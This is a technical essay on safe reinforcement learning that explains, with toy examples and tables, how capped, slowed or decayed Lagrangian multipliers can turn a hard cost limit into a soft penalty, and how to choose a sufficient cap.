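# When hard safety constraints in training become soft penalties

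## What a hard constraint promises and how training tries to keep it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as a robot's collisions, and sets a limit on it. A typical limit is an average cost of 25 per episode (one complete attempt at the task).

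The usual training code enforces a cost limit of 25 with a penalty, so it doesn't strictly forbid a cost of 26. It multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the product from the reward, and raises the weight for as long as the cost stays above 25. If the weight can rise as high as necessary, the agent should end up within the limit. If the weight stops rising too early, behaviour with a cost of 40 and a large enough reward scores better than any behaviour within the limit. Training then settles on that behaviour, though the paper describing the method may still give the limit as 25.

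A single function argument can determine whether a constraint is hard or soft. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, clamps the weight between zero and an optional upper bound after each update. A code comment beside that line gives the range as zero to infinity, which is correct by default because the bound is unset. If a user sets the bound, the program may be solving a different problem, but the comment and the cost limit in the settings stay the same.

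### Return, cost and limit

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the de facto standard for the field. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d. A policy π assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. Its return J_R(π) is the expected total reward and its cost J_C(π) the expected total cost, and many papers discount later steps by a factor below 1 in both sums. The problem is then:

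maximise J_R(π) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 25 would allow an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. This limit is common. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used it as one of two limits on each of eight simulated robot tasks. Safety training of language models can take the same form, with helpfulness as the return and harmfulness as the cost.

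A policy is feasible if it keeps J_C ≤ d, and returns matter only when comparing feasible policies. Ray and colleagues therefore rank every trained agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns.

### Two meanings of "hard"

Researchers use the word "hard" for two different promises. The stricter one is that no step may break the rule. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises this as h(x_t) ≤ 0 at every time step t, where h is a function that is zero or negative exactly in the safe states. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count such rules among the most common constraints in real applications and say that driving and robot manipulation need them. The looser promise, given by the formula above, is that the expected total must not exceed d. A policy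 with no unsafe steps in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth averages 25 per episode, so it meets a limit of 25.

Most published methods limit cost only on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted representative work by type of constraint. Of the 46 entries in their table, 22 limit the expected cumulative cost, and another four limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is also an average. Twelve require safety with probability one. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise found that most methods built on constrained Markov decision processes use cumulative cost, and *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) contrasts its own per-step constraint with the widely studied cumulative ones. According to Wachi and colleagues,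 methods for cumulative limits usually aim to satisfy them once training has converged, and the cost may exceed the limit before then.

A very low average limit does restrict how often individual episodes can be unsafe. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.01 guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains any. At a limit of 25, the inequality guarantees nothing, since a probability is never above 1. A limit of zero bans unsafe steps outright, because costs cannot be negative.

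So an average limit guarantees fairly little about what happens on a given day. It is still hard in the sense that no amount of return makes exceeding it acceptable, but training code can lose that property too.

### The multiplier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Lagrangian relaxation as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. The method folds the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ, a weight that can take any value from zero upwards:

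max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The inner minimum makes this equivalent to the constrained problem. A policy that breaks the limit by one unit scores J_R − λ, and since λ can be as large as one likes, the minimum is minus infinity. For a feasible policy, the term in brackets is zero or negative, so the minimum lies at λ = 0 and the score is J_R. Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization* sets out the same argument for optimisation problems in general. An infeasible policy therefore scores below every feasible one, however much reward it earns, but only because λ has no upper bound. If λ is bounded, the penalty for breaking the limit is finite, and a large enough return can outweigh it.

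No program can evaluate that inner minimum for every policy, so in practice the order flips: the algorithm looks for the best policy at the current λ and then adjusts λ. The swap is legitimate because constrained Markov decision processes have a zero duality gap, meaning that both orders give the same value; *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) relies on a 2019 proof of this. It is also convenient. With λ held fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays the reward minus λ times the cost, and any standard algorithm can work on that. After measuring the average cost of recent episodes, the program updates the multiplier:

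λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the dual step size, the learning rate of the multiplier λ. λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, and the maximum with zero stops λ from becoming negative, which would penalise safe behaviour. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) has the policy learn on a faster timescale than λ, so that the policy has roughly adapted to one value of λ before the next update.

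This update keeps raising λ as long as the policy exceeds the limit. If the cost is 5 over the limit and the step size is 0.01, each update adds 0.05 to λ. If λ settles at a positive value, J_C must equal d, and if it settles at zero, the policy is within the limit without any penalty.

The mechanism works reasonably well on benchmarks. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores cost, with a Lagrangian version of it on 18 simulated robot environments. The Lagrangian version's violation averaged 2.6% of plain PPO's. Its return was 24% of plain PPO's, which gives some idea of how much reward an agent can gain by violating the constraints.

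### A worked example

In a toy problem, a policy chooses a cost c from 0 to 100 and earns a return of 20√c, and the limit on c is 25. Without the limit, the best choice is c = 100, with a return of 200. The limit lowers the best choice to c = 25 and the return to 100.

For a fixed λ, the agent maximises 20√c − λ(c − 25). The return grows at a rate of 10/√c per unit of cost, so the agent accepts more cost until that rate falls to λ, at c = 100/λ². (For λ below 1, this point is beyond the end of the range, and the agent stays at c = 100.) To put the optimum at the limit, c = 25, the multiplier must equal the rate there, so λ* = 10/√25 = 2.

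The update reaches this value without anyone having to calculate it. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.01, and the agent fully re-optimises between updates. At each of the first two updates the cost is 100, a violation of 75, so λ rises to 0.75 and then 1.5. The agent's cost then drops to about 44, and λ moves to 1.69, 1.79, 1.85 and on towards 2 as the cost approaches 25.

The number 2 is what economists call a shadow price, the extra return gained at the margin per unit of additional permitted cost. Relaxing the limit from 25 to 26, for example, would raise the best return from 100 to about 102. A penalty of 2 per unit of cost makes the agent indifferent to a small step over the limit, and a smaller penalty makes the step worth taking. Stricter limits have higher shadow prices: 5 at a limit of 4, 10 at a limit of 1, and 100 at a limit of 0.01. In this example, the shadow price grows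 without bound as the limit approaches zero.

In a real task nobody knows the curve in advance. Spoor and colleagues estimated it for their eight tasks by training policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotting return against cost. The slope differed between tasks and between limits within one task, so a multiplier large enough for one setting can be far too small for another.

### Weighted sums, hinge penalties and constraints

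Two simpler objectives resemble the constraint closely enough that people mix them up with it. A fixed weighted sum subtracts a constant times the cost, J_R − w·J_C, and makes no reference to a limit. A hinge penalty subtracts a constant times the violation, J_R − w·(J_C − d)+, where the plus sign means that the bracket counts as zero once the cost is at or below d. In the toy problem they lead to the following choices:

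| Weight w | Fixed weighted sum | Hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | cost 64, return 160 | cost 64, return 160 |
| 2 | cost 25, return 100 | cost 25, return 100 |
| 4 | cost 6.25, return 50 | cost 25, return 100 |

The hard constraint doesn't require choosing a weight, but both penalty methods do. The fixed weighted sum gives the right answer at exactly one weight, and above it the agent gives up return to be safer than the limit requires. The hinge penalty gives the right answer at every weight from 2 upwards, because it doesn't penalise cost up to 25 and penalises any further cost by more than the return it brings. Optimisation researchers call it an exact penalty in that range. Below 2, both objectives penalise violations by less than the return they bring, and the two columns agree.

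Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that the Lagrangian method reduces to the fixed weighted sum when the dual step size is zero. They criticise this weighted sum but exempt classical methods that penalise only the violation. The toy problem suits the weighted sum because its return curve flattens as cost rises. Ramirez and colleagues give a small problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, whose curve bends the other way. There, any weight below 1 gives the same solution as having no limit, and any weight above 1 pushes sin x to zero. No weight gives a solution at the limit, but the Lagrangian method reaches it once its multiplier updates include some damping.

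They also trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as dual step sizes, 15 did. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a working weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

### Why researchers preferred limits

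OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced the benchmark that Ray and colleagues used in their experiments. It explains the preference for constraints with the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

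Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out the correct penalty for a safety specification before training, and that a fixed penalty does not address safety during training, even if its optimum is safe. They also note that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that past some point a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. Unlike a weighted sum, a limit specifies that point.

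A hand-set penalty weight that works for one robot can also fail for another. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25%. A penalty weight of 0.1 brought one walking robot down to 13.6% but left a swimming robot at 32.8%. A weight of 100 cut the swimmer's torque to 2.4%, but it also cut the swimmer's reward to about an eighth of the unpenalised figure and still left a humanoid robot at 30.5%. With their adaptive multiplier, torque ended between 15.2% and 26.7% without any retuning of the weight, slightly over the limit on three of the six robots.

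The argument most relevant to safety claims is about accountability. Ramirez and colleagues note that a stated limit is a claim about the trained model that outsiders can check. Loosening the limit is visible, whereas lowering a penalty weight loosens the requirement just as effectively but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit mere preferences, and Ray and colleagues accept that a constraint is only as good as its cost function. Still, the case for a limit seems strong when a requirement is supposed to be non-negotiable.

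It depends, though, on an unrestricted multiplier, which is awkward to train with. OmniSafe's user guide, *Lagrangian Methods*, warns of overshoot and sensitivity to settings. A large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier λ can leave the agent with little reward, and a small one can leave it breaking the limit. Programmers respond by capping λ, slowing it with a small dual step size, or annealing it on a schedule. They also clip costs or gradients and rescale the cost signal before it reaches the policy. Caps are as old as the modern methods. The algorithm of Tessler and colleagues projects λ onto a range from zero to λ_max, and a footnote allows λ_max to be infinite if every local minimum of the cost is a feasible policy.

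## What a cap on the multiplier does

Suppose the code clamps λ between zero and a cap C, as the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues does with λ_max. The inner minimum in the Lagrangian formula then runs over a shorter range:

max over π, min over 0 ≤ λ ≤ C, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For any single policy, J_C(π) − d is a fixed number. The expression is therefore a straight line in λ, and its minimum lies at one end of the range. For a policy within the limit the line is flat or rising, so the minimum lies at λ = 0 and the policy scores J_R. For a policy over the limit the line falls, so the minimum lies at λ = C and the policy scores J_R − C(J_C − d). One expression covers both cases:

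J_R(π) − C(J_C(π) − d)+

This is the hinge penalty with weight C.

How far it softens the limit depends on the size of C. In the toy problem, with return 20√c and a limit of 25, different caps lead to these choices:

| Cap C | Cost | Violation | Return | Return minus C × violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 200 | 125 |
| 1.5 | 44.4 | 19.4 | 133.3 | 104.2 |
| 1.9 | 27.7 | 2.7 | 105.3 | 100.1 |
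| 2 or more | 25 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With a cap of 1, the agent chooses the same cost as it would with no cost limit. With a cap of 2 or more, the hinge penalty is exact and the cap doesn't change the optimum. Capping a multiplier therefore softens a constraint only if the cap is too low.

When the cap is too low, the limit stops influencing training. With a cap of 1.5 and a step size of 0.01, λ goes from 0 to 0.75 to 1.5, just as it did without a cap. Each later update adds about 0.19, which the clamp then removes. In this state, called saturation, the agent maximises J_R − 1.5·J_C plus a constant. The weights in that sum are fixed, so limits of 40, 25 and 10 would all produce the same cost of 44.4.

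Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, observed this in a simulated building. Each day their program used the weather forecast to choose one of eight thermostat schedules, aiming to save energy while keeping thermal discomfort within an average budget of 10 kelvin-hours a day. It multiplied discomfort by the smallest multiplier that brought the estimated average down to 10, or by the cap if that multiplier was larger than the cap. Meeting the budget required a multiplier of 0.31. With a cap of 0.1, the multiplier stayed at the cap and discomfort stayed near 29 for the whole run, compared with about 35 under a policy that ignores comfort. Energy use was well below that of the best policy within the budget, so the run would have looked successful to anyone who checked only energy use. With caps of 5 and 10, discomfort settled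 very close to the budget, and the two runs coincided.

### How far over the limit a capped agent can go

One guarantee survives under any cap, provided training finds the global optimum of the capped problem. Let π_C be that optimum, v its violation, and π* the constrained optimum. Since π* meets the limit, it pays no penalty and scores J_R(π*). The capped optimum must score at least as much:

J_R(π_C) − C·v ≥ J_R(π*)

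Rearranging gives

v ≤ (J_R(π_C) − J_R(π*)) / C

The derivation doesn't use convexity or require knowing λ*. In the toy problem with a cap of 1.5, the bound is 33.3/1.5 = 22.2, and the actual violation is 19.4. In practice J_R(π*) is unknown, but π_C outscores every feasible policy, not just π*, so the return of any policy known to be safe can replace J_R(π*) in the bound. With the policy c = 16, which earns 80, the bound loosens to 35.6. If training stops short of the optimum by an amount e, the numerator grows by e.

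This bound is weak as a way of choosing a cap in advance. Someone who knows only that returns lie between 0 and 200 can conclude that v ≤ 200/C, and would need a cap of 200 to guarantee a violation of at most 1, even though a cap of 2 would have been enough.

A much better bound is available when C exceeds λ* and strong duality holds (this is the zero duality gap of the previous section, together with a λ* that attains it). Strong duality means that at λ* no policy has a Lagrangian score above the return of the constrained optimum:

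J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ J_R(π*) for every π

So a policy with violation v can earn at most λ*·v more than π*. Now suppose that training ends with a policy whose hinge score is within e of the best possible. The best possible score is at least J_R(π*), so J_R(π) − C·v ≥ J_R(π*) − e. Each unit of violation gains at most λ* and costs C, and putting the two inequalities together gives

v ≤ e / (C − λ*)

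With no optimisation error the violation is zero, so the hinge penalty is exact. With some error, the guarantee weakens as the cap C gets closer to λ*. For an error of 1 in the toy problem, a cap of 2.1 guarantees a violation of at most 10, a cap of 2.5 at most 2, and a cap of 4 at most 0.5. (The true worst cases are about 5.2, 1.9 and 0.5.) Training never optimises perfectly, so a cap just above λ* can allow a large violation even though the penalty is exact in theory.

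Several proofs contain this bound. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) has it in the same form, with C − λ* in the denominator. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume that C is at least 2λ*, so C − λ* is at least C/2 and the violation is at most 2e/C.

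When C = λ*, the bound gives no guarantee, because different costs can receive the same score. If the toy return were 2c instead of 20√c, a cap of 2 would give every cost from 25 to 100 a score of 50. Such ties are normal in constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, because the curve of best return against limit consists of straight segments. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) therefore requires the penalty weight to be strictly larger than the multiplier. The exactness theorem in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) allows them to be equal, which is slightly too permissive.

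Exactness also depends on the kink in the hinge penalty, where the slope jumps from zero to C as soon as the agent exceeds the limit. The slope of a smooth penalty such as β·v² rises gradually from zero, so in the toy problem the agent always exceeds the limit, by about 1/β when β is large. *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) draws the same contrast between the hinge and various smooth penalties.

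### Choosing a sufficient cap without knowing λ*

Nobody knows λ* before training, but a strictly feasible policy gives an upper bound on it. Suppose a safe policy has cost d − δ, so that it stays below the limit by a margin δ. Putting this policy into the strong-duality inequality gives J_R(safe) + λ*·δ ≤ J_R(π*), and hence

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(safe)) / δ

This is Ding and colleagues' bound in the notation used here. The right-hand side is the average return gained per unit of cost when moving from the safe policy to the limit. When returns diminish, the last unit of cost before the limit adds no more return than the average, and the first unit beyond the limit adds no more than the last unit before it.

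In the toy problem, the policy c = 0 has a reward of 0 and a margin of 25, so λ* is at most 100/25 = 4. The policy c = 16 has a reward of 80 and a margin of 9, which lowers the bound to (100 − 80)/9, or about 2.22. A safe policy closer to the limit gives a tighter bound, as long as J_R(π*) is known.

It usually isn't, but any upper bound on J_R(π*) can replace it. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) states the lemma in this more general form. One upper bound is the largest return the task allows, here 200. A sharper one comes from a training run at a fixed multiplier, because the best Lagrangian score at any λ is at least J_R(π*). At λ = 1.5 that score is 104.2. The table shows the resulting bounds on λ*, whose true value is 2:

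| Safe policy | Margin | Return | With J_R(π*) = 100 | With upper bound 104.2 | With upper bound 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 4.2 | 8 |
| c = 16 | 9 | 80 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| c = 24 | 1 | 98 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 102 |

When the upper bound on J_R(π*) is crude, the policy nearest the limit is the worst choice, because its small margin magnifies the error. It seems better to use a safe policy with a comfortable margin, even if its reward is low. The figure of 104.2 is also valid only if the run at λ = 1.5 found the global maximum. If the run stopped early, its score would be lower, and the upper bound might be too low.

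The violation bound divides by C − λ*, so a sensible cap is about twice the certified value. The losses in Pandit and colleagues' experiments lie between 0 and 1, so λ* is at most 1/δ, and they set the cap to 2/δ. For the building this gave 18, nearly sixty times the required 0.31. In a second experiment, the program chose controllers for a simulated drone and had to limit how far the drone rose above its target height. There the cap was 30 and the requirement 1.16. The certified value can therefore be much higher than necessary, but it was never too low in the cases they tested.

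Setting the cap above the required value worsens results, though apparently not by much. In the building example, a cap of 100 kept discomfort near the budget but raised the energy loss from 0.101 to 0.104, because the algorithm explores more when the cap is higher. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm uses a hinge penalty with an approximate objective at each policy update, and the worst-case approximation error grows in proportion to the penalty weight. A cap can also help prove convergence. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) projects the multiplier onto a bounded range because its proof requires bounded gradients, and it uses a strictly feasible policy to choose the range.

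The certificate gets worse as the limit gets stricter. When Pandit and colleagues tightened the drone's limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, λ* rose from 0.11 to 6.04. The best achievable average was about 0.44 cm, so there was almost no margin left and the certified cap rose to about 700. Training also converged more slowly.

At a limit of zero, the certificate is unavailable because costs cannot be negative, so no policy can stay strictly below the limit. In the toy problem, no finite cap is then sufficient, because the agent chooses c = 100/C², which is 1 for a cap of 10, 0.01 for a cap of 100, and above zero for any finite cap C. Finite constrained decision processes avoid this problem because they are linear programmes, for which a finite λ* exists whenever some policy meets the limit. A large enough cap therefore exists for them even at a limit of zero, but no safe policy can be used to calculate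 how large it must be.

### When λ* is the wrong threshold

The better violation bound and the certificate both rely on the claim that a violation of v never gains more than λ*·v. In non-convex problems this can be false. The small problem from Ramirez and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, is a convenient case:

minimise cos x over 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2, with sin x ≤ ε

Here the return is −cos x and the cost is sin x. Minimizing a fixed weighted sum, cos x + w·sin x, never reaches the constrained optimum, where sin x = ε, because the sum is concave on this interval and has its minimum at an endpoint.

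When ε = 0.5, the constrained optimum is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.866. Ramirez and colleagues derive the multiplier there as ε/√(1−ε²), which is about 0.577. If the earlier results carried over, any hinge weight above 0.577 would make the penalty exact.

Ramirez and colleagues don't give the hinge threshold, but it can be calculated from the penalised objective, cos x + C(sin x − 0.5)+. Up to π/6 there is no penalty and the objective falls to 0.866. Beyond π/6 the objective is concave, so its minimum there is at one end, either 0.866 at π/6 or C/2 at π/2. The constrained optimum is the sole minimum only if C/2 exceeds 0.866, so C must be above √3 (about 1.73), which is three times λ*.

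The reason is that λ* is the price of a small step over the limit. Here returns increase with violation, so a large step is a better deal. Going all the way to π/2 gains 0.866 for a violation of 0.5, or 1.73 per unit. In general, a hinge penalty is exact when C exceeds the highest value, over all policies that break the limit, of

(J_R(π) − J_R(π*)) / (J_C(π) − d)

When returns diminish, as in the toy problem, the first small step past the limit gives the most gain per unit of violation, and the required cap equals λ*. Otherwise the required cap can be much larger. For the cosine problem it is √((1+ε)/(1−ε)), so at ε = 0.1 the required cap is 1.11, while the multiplier is 0.10.

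*Beyond Distribution Matching* excludes such cases with an explicit condition. In minimisation form, the objective plus λ* times the amount by which the constraint function exceeds its limit must never be less than the constrained optimum. At x = π/2 this sum is 0 + 0.577 × 0.5 = 0.289, which is below 0.866, so the condition fails. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, likewise derive their exactness theorem from the convex structure of the problem they solve at each update. Zhang and colleagues state their exactness theorem for neural network policies without such a condition, and I would not rely on the theorem there.

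 The general formula shows why: a multiplier measured at the optimum carries no information about policies far from it.

The certificate computed from a safe policy can be misleading in the same way. The point x = 0 has a margin of 0.5, and moving from there to π/6 improves the objective by 0.134. The certificate formula then gives 0.27, which is below even the multiplier of 0.577.

Caps between 0.577 and 1.73 make the result depend on where training starts. With C = 1, the penalised objective has a peak at x = π/4. Gradient descent stops at the limit, π/6, if it starts to the left of the peak, and ends at π/2, the worst possible violation, if it starts to the right. Raising C to 2 makes π/6 the global optimum but only moves the peak to about 1.11, so training that starts beyond the peak still ends at π/2. With alternating updates, an agent that fully re-optimises for each λ jumps between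 0 and π/2 as λ crosses 1, and never settles at π/6 even if the cap is high enough.

### Randomised policies and neural networks

Randomisation removes the difficulty. Suppose the agent may toss a fair coin between x = 0 and x = π/2. Its average sin x is 0.5, which meets the limit, and its average cos x is also 0.5, far better than the 0.866 of the best fixed choice. By varying the odds, the agent can reach every point on the straight line between the two extremes. Each extra unit of average cost now gains exactly 1, so λ* = 1 and any cap above 1 is exact. The certificate from x = 0 also works again and gives 0.5/0.5 = 1. (The coin toss meets the limit only on average, and half of the attempts have the highest possible cost.)

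*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that constrained decision processes allow this kind of mixing in general. The proof uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which records the discounted share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so they are linear in the occupancy measure. The set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, meaning that for any two policies and any proportions, some randomised policy has exactly the mixed shares. Its return and cost are mixtures of the original returns and costs in the same proportions. The curve of best return against the cost limit therefore cannot bend upwards, so the return gained per unit of violation cannot rise as the violation grows. Strong duality follows if some policy is strictly feasible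 and rewards are bounded.

The problem can still be non-convex in the policy's parameters. Ding and colleagues construct a small decision process in which the return is not concave in those parameters and the feasible set is not convex. This need not affect the threshold for the cap, which depends only on the returns and costs that policies can reach. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, show that policies with a separate adjustable parameter for each state and action can approximate every stationary policy as closely as desired. They use the problem's hidden convexity to prove that a penalty method converges globally.

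Neural network policies may be unable to mix in the required way. Many networks for continuous control output only the mean of a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy can only spread its choices around a point between 0 and π/2, so it can't randomize between just those two actions. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, most commonly used policies are not universal approximators. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that strong duality generally fails when the policy has a restricted parametric form.

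For sufficiently flexible networks the loss is small. Suppose a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, counting the summed differences in action probabilities. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual problem then has a value within

(B_0 + λB)·ε/(1 − γ)

of the unrestricted optimum. B_0 and B are the largest reward and cost per step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the fraction equals 1, so the loss is at most B_0 + λB, where the total return could be as high as 100·B_0.

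A duality gap also has a simple effect on the violation bound. Let g be the gap, and let λ° be the multiplier at which the best Lagrangian score is lowest. Repeating the earlier steps gives, for C above λ°,

v ≤ (e + g) / (C − λ°)

The gap acts like additional optimisation error. In the cosine problem without randomisation, g is 0.366 and λ° is 1, so a cap of 1.7 allows a violation of up to 0.52. The actual violation is 0.5. So for a network policy, a cap slightly above the multiplier may leave a substantial violation even after perfect training, while a cap several times higher reduces the violation the gap can cause. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that a strictly feasible policy within the restricted class still bounds λ°. For a given network, g is usually unknown.

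## How slow updates, annealing, clipping and rescaling weaken a constraint

Some safeguards can hold the multiplier down without an explicit upper bound, which makes them harder to find in the code than a cap. Others leave the multiplier alone but change the cost it multiplies. Like a cap, both kinds soften the constraint if they prevent the penalty per unit of true cost, as it enters the policy update, from reaching λ*.

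### Slow updates

Programmers choose a small dual step size, which is the multiplier's learning rate, because a fast-moving multiplier makes training unstable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, compared safe learning methods on six simulated tasks and found the Lagrangian ones sensitive to this rate. Oscillations in the multiplier λ appeared in the learning curves, and a higher rate could sharply reduce performance. They recommend keeping the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's. A slow multiplier also gives the agent time to learn its task under one level of penalty before the penalty rises, according to Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*.

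Both reasons concern the speed of λ relative to the policy. Neither ensures that λ gets high enough before training ends. Each update adds at most η times the violation, so if v_t is the violation at update t, then after T updates

λ_T ≤ λ_0 + η(v_1 + v_2 + … + v_T)

The right-hand side is an implied cap. In the toy problem, the agent stays at a cost of 100 while λ is below 1, so the violation is 75 at every update. With η = 0.0001, 100 updates raise λ from 0 to 0.75, and training ends with a cost of 100 and a return of 200, the same as with no limit. In a longer run, the behaviour doesn't change until update 134, and the cost takes about 800 updates to fall to 28.

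The code works correctly in this run, with no upper bound on λ and every update following the formula. But the step size, the number of updates and the largest possible violation limit how high λ can rise, and this limit can be calculated beforehand. The safe policy c = 0 from the previous section gave an upper bound of 4 on λ*. At 0.0075 per update, reaching 4 takes at least 534 updates, and it is sensible to allow several times more because the violation shrinks as λ rises, which makes later updates smaller.

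The inequality also implies that the agent must accumulate at least 2/η units of violation to raise λ from 0 to 2, where η is the step size. That is 200 units for a step size of 0.01 and 20,000 for a step size of 0.0001. This matters if the agent learns on a real machine.

A decaying step size can limit how large λ gets, however long training runs. Suppose η starts at 0.001 and the program multiplies it by 0.9 after each update. The step sizes then add up to 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, so λ can never exceed 0.01 × 75 = 0.75. Convergence proofs usually require step sizes with an infinite sum, which excludes such schedules. A schedule of 0.001/t meets that requirement, but λ would need roughly 350,000 updates to exceed 1 in the toy problem, so meeting the requirement gives little assurance in practice.

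The 70% classification test by Ramirez and colleagues provides a published check of the ceiling on λ. Without a constraint, their linear classifier gives the chosen class an average probability of about 50%, which violates the target by 0.2. Training lasts 10,000 iterations, so λ can reach at most about 2,000η, and it must reach 1.83 to meet the target.

| Dual step size η | Ceiling (2,000η) | Final λ | Average probability |
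|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50.3% |
| 0.000215 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 50.7% |
| 0.00046 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 51.9% |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 1.63 | 59.6% |
| 0.00215 | 4.3 | 1.86 | 70.0% |
| 0.0046 to 100 | 9.2 or more | 1.83 | 69.9% to 70.0% |

For the smallest step sizes, the final multiplier nearly equals the ceiling because the violation barely changes. At η = 0.001, the ceiling is above 1.83 but the run still fell short of λ*, so a ceiling slightly above λ* is not enough.

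The same values all failed as fixed penalty weights because the required weight, 1.83, lies between two neighbouring values, 1 and 2.15. Weights up to 1 left the probability at 54% or below, and weights of 2.15 or more raised it to at least 75%. The weight that came closest, 2.15, gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the successful Lagrangian runs.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty weight determines which problem training solves, while a dual step size only determines how well training solves it. That is right if training can continue indefinitely, but the distinction is less clear under a fixed training budget. The run that stopped at λ = 0.87 ended at 51.9%, which is about what a fixed weight of that size would have produced, given that fixed weights of 0.46 and 1 gave 51.1% and 54.2%.

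Slowing the multiplier's updates can be a deliberate way to soften a constraint. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2022) describes an earlier method that tunes the multiplier's learning rate during training, so that some constraints become soft if the agent hasn't satisfied them after a while.

### One-way updates

Sun and colleagues also let their multipliers rise but never fall. Their agent adjusts the power output of a simulated nuclear plant to follow electricity demand, and must keep two temperatures within limits. The update clips the constraint signal so that λ grows while a temperature is out of range and otherwise stays the same. They say this prevents the agent from alternating between safe and unsafe policies.

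One-way updates can reduce return unnecessarily, though they don't soften the constraint. With a step size of 0.03 in the toy problem, the first update takes λ from 0 to 2.25. Ordinary updates would bring λ back to 2 and the cost to 25. A one-way multiplier stays at 2.25, with a cost of 19.8 and a return of 89 instead of 100. Noise makes this worse because random overestimates of the cost raise λ and underestimates never lower it. If the code also caps λ, it may rise to the cap. The agent then maximises a fixed weighted sum again, with a weight that is probably too high.

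In the power-plant tests, the agent with learned multipliers broke a temperature limit 0.15% of the time. Agents with a fixed multiplier did so 37% of the time at 0.1, 9% at 0.2, and 0.3% to 0.5% at values between 0.3 and 0.5, which are close to the learned ones. The small difference between that last group and the learned multipliers may be partly chance, since 0.5 did slightly worse than 0.4.

### Multiplier decay

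Some algorithms shrink the multiplier a little at every update. The motive is theoretical as much as practical. The standard guarantees for Lagrangian training apply to a random mixture of all the policies from the run, while the final policy, the one people deploy, may keep oscillating. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use decay to obtain guarantees for the final policy. In the notation used here, and leaving out their upper bound on λ, the update is

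λ ← max(0, (1 − ηε)λ + η(J_C − d))

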